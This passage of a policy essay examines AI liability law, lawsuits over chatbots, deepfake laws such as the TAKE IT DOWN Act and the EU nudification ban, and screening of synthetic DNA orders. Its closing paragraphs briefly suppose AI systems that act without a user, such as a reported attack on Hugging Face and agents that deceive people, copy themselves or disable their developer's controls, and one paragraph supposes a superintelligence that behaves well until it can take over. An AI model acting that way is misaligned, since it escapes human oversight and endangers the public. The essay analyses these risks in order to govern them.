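Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, such as by having an unsafe design or a missing warning, but need not prove carelessness. Lawyers usually plead several kinds of claim together. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) combines negligence, defective design and failure to warn with "negligent entrustment", which means giving something dangerous to someone the defendant had reason to think would misuse it.

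| Possible defendant | Example | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Proving a fault in a system that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Host | A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers | The host may know little about the model or its users |
| Deployer | A clinic that uses the model to advise patients | The clinic may have had no way to discover the fault |
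| User | A criminal who uses the model to break into a network | The criminal is often unknown, abroad or unable to pay |

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone furthest in applying product liability to software. Its new rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replace a 1985 directive. They cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write them into national law by the same date. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial update makes them count as new.

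Software is a product under the directive whether people install it or use it over the internet, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability to keep learning after sale. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, even if its warnings list every conceivable danger.

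Proving a defect in an AI model would be very hard for an ordinary person. The directive therefore makes it easier in several steps:

1. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
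3. If the claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect was the cause.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, but a patient injured by an AI tool's advice would not have to explain how the model works, which probably no one could do fully.

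The directive sets no ceiling on damages, and a claimant normally has ten years from the product's release to sue. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost private data. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would not.

A developer also escapes liability if it proves that the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can show a public interest in doing so.

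The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Posting such software on a public site does not by itself make it commercial, but charging for it does. So does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the maker uses the data only to improve the software. A university that publishes a model's weights is therefore probably exempt.

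Moonshot's position is less clear, because it published Kimi K3's weights for free but sells access to the same model. A free product can still be part of a business, so a claimant could argue that the release served to attract paying customers. Moonshot could reply that the download and the paid service are separate. The directive also describes open-source software in terms of source code, and courts will have to decide how that applies to weights.

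A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a model and supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. An anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives the result away probably falls outside the directive.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It covered negligence and other fault-based claims, which can also be brought against deployers and users. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so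 later that year. The hospital in the example would now have to rely on its own country's negligence law, without any special help in obtaining evidence about the model.

### Chatbot cases in American courts

In the United States, courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer of Florida, killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims against the company, its founders and Google to go ahead, as the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports.

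The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She also declined, at that stage, to treat its output as speech protected by the First Amendment. One trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts, so Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* overstates the decision's effect in calling it a "complete game-changer". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

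The decision also left open whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. This 1996 law generally bars lawsuits against an online service over content supplied by others. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts are handling AI claims under ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and defamation, while Section 230 remains a strong defence for traditional platforms.

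OpenAI faces a larger group of cases, twelve of which the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide because OpenAI designed it to please users and tested it too little. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as a "software based service", and the product claims could fail if the court agrees. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

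A related federal case shows how slowly the courts are moving. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned only whether two suits over the same events could proceed at once.

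The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are a better guide to liability for misuse, because the gunman used ChatGPT and then attacked other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October the company asked a court to dismiss three of these suits, and also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept that argument broadly, people hurt by AI-assisted crime will rarely be able to recover damages from developers.

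The lawsuits may already have influenced companies. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, though legislators and regulators were also pressing it to act. When the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose sued OpenAI in May 2026, the company said their son had used an older version no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). A lawsuit over a model that stays on its developer's servers can therefore still protect later users.

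### Bills that extend or limit liability

Several American laws and bills would settle some of the questions that judges have left open.

| Measure | Status | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Introduced in September 2025; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first | Would treat AI systems as products and allow federal claims against developers |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
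| SB 1119 (California) | Signed on 10 September 2026 | Requires child-safety audits and crisis protocols for companion chatbots, with civil liability for breaches |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Makes certain safety audits relevant evidence in lawsuits |
| S 358 (Rhode Island) | Introduced in 2025; did not pass that year | Would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model |

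Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would allow claims for unsafe design, missing warnings and broken promises about a product, and would stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept service of lawsuits. That would make a suit easier to start, but a claimant who won would still have to find assets to collect from.

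California's SB 813 began as a way to limit liability. The March 2025 version would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model. Claims for intentional misconduct were excepted. The bill's sponsor, an organisation named Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear the loss.

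By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the presumption too. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. No developer has to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

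Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the claimant if it found a danger that the company then ignored. The clause will have little effect at first, because the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for its approved auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom moved that deadline up from 2028.

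### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil criticises American law for requiring proof of negligence. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can follow every accepted precaution and still create a serious danger. A jury can also judge much more easily whether the developer skipped a standard test than whether it should have released the model at all. Weil would therefore treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability. The developer would then have to weigh all the harm it might cause, including harm that no known precaution would prevent.

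Courts might not agree that AI belongs in the same category as dynamite, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and most come to no harm. Weil's argument is more convincing for new frontier models with dangerous abilities than for AI in general. A legislature could distinguish those models from other AI more clearly than a court could.

Strict liability alone does not deal with the largest disasters. No company could pay for a million deaths, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. In a simplified form,

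*punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident*

Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion in harm, roughly a million deaths valued at $10 million each. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion. Suppose the weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of first causing an accident that the developer could pay for. If the court would then add $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer would, before release, face an expected payment of $100 million and have reason to spend up to that amount on removing the weakness.

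The court would need an estimate of a probability that experts disagree about enormously. If one witness said 1 in 100,000 and another said 1 in 10 million, the award would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. American law also usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, that guideline would keep the award below $1 billion, less than a tenth of the $10 billion that the formula requires under the first estimate.

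Weil agrees that the proposal could also encourage companies to work hard to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but it does not cover a superintelligent AI that behaved well until it could take over, because there would be no earlier accident to punish.

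Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people without paying for them. It also lets developers, who know their models best, decide which precautions are worth taking. But liability only works for harm that developers expect to pay for, so regulators would still need the power to stop releases that could cause the worst disasters.

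### When the defendant cannot pay

Even a perfectly designed rule gives a company little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. Ignoring legal costs, a company that might cause harm can expect to pay

*expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × (damages or assets, whichever is smaller)*

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected loss to society is $10 million. Even if every claim succeeds, a company worth $50 million can lose only $50 million, so its expected payment is $50,000.

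| Assets of the defendant | Expected payment | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $10 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 10% |
| $50 million | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| $50,000 | $50 | 0.0005% |

Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove the danger entirely. Society would gain $9 million, but the company with $50 million would save only $50,000, so it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If only one victim in five could prove their case, the company's expected payment would fall to $10,000. The EU's presumptions can make a claim more likely to succeed, but they don't increase the assets a defendant has to pay it.

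As an ability gets cheaper to reproduce, smaller companies can offer it, and the judgment-proof problem gets worse. Frontier companies could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a start-up that retrains a downloaded model may not be able to, even if its model is just as dangerous.

Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's plan to require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be at least $10 million. If it cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the premium could fall to $1 million, so it would have reason to spend up to $9 million on safety. An insurer would also want to inspect the model before covering it.

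Insurers would find such a premium hard to set, because they have almost no record of large AI accidents. One flaw in a popular model could also injure many customers at once, whereas car accidents are mostly independent. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. California and New York also generally do not let people insure against punitive damages, so Weil's scheme would need new legislation there for a smaller developer to be able to pay.

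Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site, and contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the operators' liability. That would cover a serious accident, but not one on the scale of the Fukushima disaster, whose cost the Japanese government put at about 21.5 trillion yen in 2016, roughly twelve times as much. A similar pool for AI could compensate the victims of a $10 billion disaster. Its members would also have reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes. For losses beyond the pool, however, a cap removes the incentive Weil wants to create.

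### Criminals, foreign developers and open weights

When a criminal uses AI to hurt someone, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts often accept that defence, but less readily if the crime was the kind a careful defendant should have guarded against. A hotel that leaves its doors unlocked in a dangerous area may have to compensate a guest whom an intruder attacks. A developer would be in a similar position if its own tests showed that its model could carry out a cyberattack and it released the model without safeguards. A developer whose model supplied facts available in any library would have a much better defence.

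A claim of negligent entrustment is more promising if the company knew the user. A company that hosts a model may have records of a user's violent requests, earlier bans or warnings from other people. Someone who publishes a model's weights has no such records and usually never learns who downloaded the weights. A claimant suing the publisher would have to argue that publishing the weights was careless or that the model was defective when it was released.

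Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective product remains fully liable to the injured person even if a criminal caused the harm by exploiting a security flaw in it. But the directive's test of safety depends on reasonably foreseeable use, which it links to lawful and predictable behaviour. If an attacker used a model that had no such flaw to harm someone, the claimant would have to persuade a court that the public was entitled to expect safeguards against that use.

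Foreign developers are harder to reach. The EU directive lets an injured person sue the importer or the European representative of a foreign manufacturer. That works for an imported robot, but a person in Lyon can download model weights directly from a Chinese site, with no importer involved. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay, but Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, so collecting depends on whether the company has customers, bank accounts or partners outside China. Z.AI, for example, sells through Amazon Web Services, so a claimant might be able to claim the money it earns there, or sue Amazon if Amazon had itself been careless.

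Investigators may not know which model an attacker used. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980 with DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of the women's daughters. The court allowed a daughter who could not identify the maker of her mother's pills to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share. But the pills were chemically alike, whereas open-weight models differ in ability and safeguards, so a court would have little reason to make every publisher pay for an attack that only some of their models could have supported.

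Liability can influence the release of open weights mainly before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The prospect of liability would give a developer with offices and assets in the United States or Europe reason to test a model, remove dangerous knowledge from it or keep its weights private.

Requiring developers to carry liability insurance would increase the pressure on them before release. The insurer would have to cover every copy for years without being able to see what users did with it. It might charge a very high premium or refuse, and a developer that could not get cover could not lawfully publish. Compulsory insurance could therefore amount to a ban on open weights for dangerous models, imposed by insurers rather than a regulator. Anonymous uploaders and developers beyond the law's reach would ignore the requirement.

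The most useful defendants in attacks that use existing open-weight models may be the companies whose products are hacked. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury that results from its failure to supply a security update, even if a hacker exploited the flaw. The maker of a networked insulin pump therefore has a financial reason to fix the pump's security flaws, regardless of which model finds them or who published its weights.

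## Rules on uses: sexual deepfakes and synthetic DNA

Rules on uses apply whichever model people use, so they can still have an effect after a dangerous ability has spread. Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or in sexual acts. Free models can make them from a single photograph, and delaying the release of new models would not change that. In biology, chatbots and protein-design programs that might help an attacker are also widely available, but the attacker would still need physical material, such as synthetic DNA. Legislators have so far done much more about deepfakes.

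### How open image models spread the ability

When deepfakes became popular in 2017, making a good one took skill and many pictures of the victim, so most victims were celebrities. In August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model that ran on an ordinary gaming card. Its safety filter was separate software that users could remove. They could also train the model further on a few dozen photographs of one person and share the result as a small add-on file. Newer editing models need only one photograph. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, describes how open-source tools and users who made images for one another extended the abuse to ordinary people.

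Many users get fake nudes by uploading a photograph to a "nudify" website rather than running a model themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted 181 such sites with an average of over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

People can also find the tools on respectable sites. The research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to one simple instruction. The group then put up its own tool, which recorded requests without producing images, and received more than 1,000 requests in a week. The group's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were sexual, and that most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Nearly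 7 per cent targeted a child. One tool over one week is a small sample, but the requests came from users who did not know they were part of a test.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual deepfakes, but enforcing them more strictly would not affect copies of the models elsewhere. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that users later uploaded much of Civitai's collection of models for making celebrity pornography to Hugging Face.

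### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States responded with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real or made with AI. It does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private.

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) explains that the duty applies to services that mainly host users' content and to those that regularly publish such images, but not to email or broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

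A breach is easy to see. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* points out that the FTC can check whether a platform has published the required notice, and one complaint can show that an image stayed up after a valid request. But a victim has to find the image first. A slightly altered copy may also need a new request, and copies on other sites do.

The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to complain if a platform had not acted within 48 hours. As of early December, the agency did not appear to have brought a public case against a platform.

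Prosecutors have been more active. In April James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act. He had sent real and AI-generated nude images to at least six women, made a deepfake video of one of them in a sexual act with her father, and sent it to her colleagues. Blocking one or two AI tools would hardly have stopped him, since he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to Hindustan Times' *Melania Trump hails first conviction in US under Take It Down Act*.

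In September a court sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act allows at most three years for an offence involving a minor, so much of the sentence presumably came from his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. Existing law already punished offenders like him severely. The Act makes more difference when someone publishes a deepfake of an adult and commits no other crime.

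### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began editing photographs on request, and users asked it to undress the people in them. According to 444, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

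Grok ran on its owner's servers, so the owner could still change it. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the tool from putting real people in revealing clothes. The change was incomplete at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that it did not apply to a separate Grok assistant on X, and that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on 15 January.

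Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), in the worst cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. But Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits for AI chatbots. In October it was still working towards a decision, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

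The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. She asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the one it had. Her criticism is fair, since the case involved a well-known company and plainly illegal images. X changed its product within weeks, but it faced bad publicity and the threat of penalties at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

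### The EU ban and action against nudify services

The EU nevertheless added a ban to its AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes its three parts. Nobody may place an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or sell a system without reasonable safeguards against this use. Deployers may not use AI to make such content. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

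The duty to provide safeguards matters most for general image generators, whose makers can truthfully say they built them for something else. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official from Luxembourg's data protection authority as saying that the ban concerns a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself". The ban permits sexual images if everyone depicted has consented, and it excludes fictional characters. It may not cover a teenager who uses a downloaded model at home, because the AI Act generally does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. National criminal law would have to deal with that case.

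Nine of the ten most visited nudify sites in the EU were still online on the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes. Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) reports tests by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator, which used an AI-generated photograph to avoid abusing a real person. None of the ten sites refused the picture, and five produced a nude free of charge. One day is too short to judge the ban, but some governments were also unprepared. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had made temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

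The tests also showed how authorities could put pressure on sites whose owners they cannot find. All ten sites used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Authorities can locate these firms and contact their lawyers. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading.

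Earlier actions had mixed results. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 about ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. In May 2025 Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it. Meta sued one company for advertising nudify tools on its platforms, but the advertising continued, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. According to beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Indicator reviewed 85 nudify sites and concluded that the industry had adapted to the closures.

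There is no good evidence that the rules have reduced the harm. The ten sites in the December analysis had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. The earlier figure of 40 million a month covered 181 sites and counted visitors rather than visits, so the two figures do not show a trend, but business had clearly not collapsed. An American child protection centre received over 1.5 million tips related to AI-generated content in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*, but tips are no better as a measure because they also increase when companies search harder. A survey that asked young people the same questions every year would show more.

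### Screening DNA orders

Researchers use synthetic DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests and much other ordinary work. They send a sequence to a company, which builds the DNA to match. A careful supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a biologist reviews any match, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it refuses the order and may tell the authorities.

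*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) describes screening synthetic DNA orders as a way to stop dangerous pathogens passing from digital design to physical reality. Screening works at a physical bottleneck that comes after any use of a model. A supplier can refuse an order whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, and better algorithms do not remove the need for delivery. But screening would not stop someone who stole a pathogen from a laboratory or collected one from nature, so governments need separate controls for those routes.

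Much of the industry screens DNA orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol, and the consortium has said that they represent about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. But an attacker can choose a supplier that does not screen, so the remaining 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests. Suppliers that screen also bear costs that their competitors can avoid.

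In the United States, a 2024 federal framework requires people with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement doesn't apply to privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days, but in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so, according to Legis1 (2026).

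Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for suppliers. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it provides for audits, a way to recognise suspicious orders split between companies, and fines of up to $750,000. This bill, too, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports it and notes that many leading American firms already follow such standards, so the main burden would fall on those that don't.

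The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology bill, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. British guidance from 2024 recommends that suppliers screen but does not require it. Hovde and colleagues cite an analysis for Britain that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on guesses about how often someone would attempt an attack and how many people it would kill.

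AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science, that screening software often missed AI-designed variants of harmful proteins. They told the software's makers before publishing and worked with them on a fix. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The result is encouraging because suppliers could update their software, which nobody can do for every copy of an open-weight model. But the updated programs still missed about 3 per cent of those variants, and design tools will improve.

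### Benchtop synthesis machines

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the sequence. Current machines mostly make short pieces, and joining them into longer ones takes more work and skill. If the machines improve enough, screening of commercial orders will cover less of the DNA that people make.

The chokepoint would then move to the companies that make the machines and their chemical supplies. They could check each buyer and build screening into the machine, and the 2024 American framework already includes a request for manufacturers to take part. Someone who owns a machine may try to disable its checks, much as the owner of a downloaded model can train away its refusals. A machine is still easier to control than a file because it can't be copied for free and needs fresh supplies. However, a machine that escapes control can make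 DNA many times, while a DNA supplier's mistake lets through only one order. Resale also needs rules, since the manufacturer's check covers only the first buyer.

### Identifiable companies

In both fields, authorities can find a company to hold responsible even if they cannot find the model or its user.

| | US removal duty | EU nudification ban | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Platforms that host users' content | Companies that supply or deploy AI systems | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines |
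| How a breach shows | An image is still up 48 hours after a valid request | A tool undresses a test photograph | An audit finds missing checks |
| What weakens the rule | Private channels and foreign sites | Models on private computers | Suppliers that don't screen and uncontrolled machines |

These rules leave legitimate users mostly alone, as the purpose test in the chemical weapons treaty does, and they need no compute threshold.

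Failure does much more harm in biology. Each deepfake harms a particular person, so a rule that prevents half of them does a lot of good. One successful biological attack could kill many people, and a screening system that stops most attempts may still let one through. Governments therefore also need controls on laboratories and pathogens, and plans for containing an outbreak.

### Offenders, surveillance and AI without a user

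Criminal punishment comes after the harm, and only if the police find the offender. A rough measure of how much it deters is

*expected punishment = chance of conviction × length of sentence*

If 1 in 1,000 people who publish a sexual deepfake go to prison for two years, the expected punishment is less than 18 hours. Longer sentences would add little to this unless the police also caught more offenders. Prison would not deter some people anyway. Strahler was on pre-trial release for similar conduct when federal prosecutors charged him, and an attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear prison.

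Duties on companies partly answer this objection because they can prevent harm before anyone commits a crime. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped draft the EU ban, wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A DNA supplier can likewise refuse an order from someone whom no punishment would deter. But customer checks can fail. A supplier that asked only for a business name might have accepted orders from the front companies that Aum Shinrikyo used to buy chemicals.

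These duties can also lead to more surveillance. The FTC's chairman asked platforms to consider storing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image they remove and sharing it with other organisations. A platform can then block the same picture when someone uploads it again, without anyone looking at other users' pictures. But a system that compares every upload with a list of abusive images could later compare it with a list of political ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the 48-hour deadline would encourage platforms to remove lawful material without checking, and might put pressure on encrypted services. Congress could reduce these risks by penalising false removal requests and clearly exempting encrypted messages. Screening DNA affects far fewer people, though suppliers learn about customers' unpublished research. The Senate bill therefore calls for a way to detect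 split orders while protecting privacy.

Use-based rules are weakest when an AI system acts without a human user. No user told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer may owe damages for such an act, but criminal liability usually requires a person who intended or recklessly risked the harm. Supplier checks would still help in some cases. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order from an AI agent as easily as one from a person, and if it requires a verified human customer, the agent has to deceive or recruit someone. A system that only copied itself to other computers or disabled its developer's controls would never have to pass such a check.
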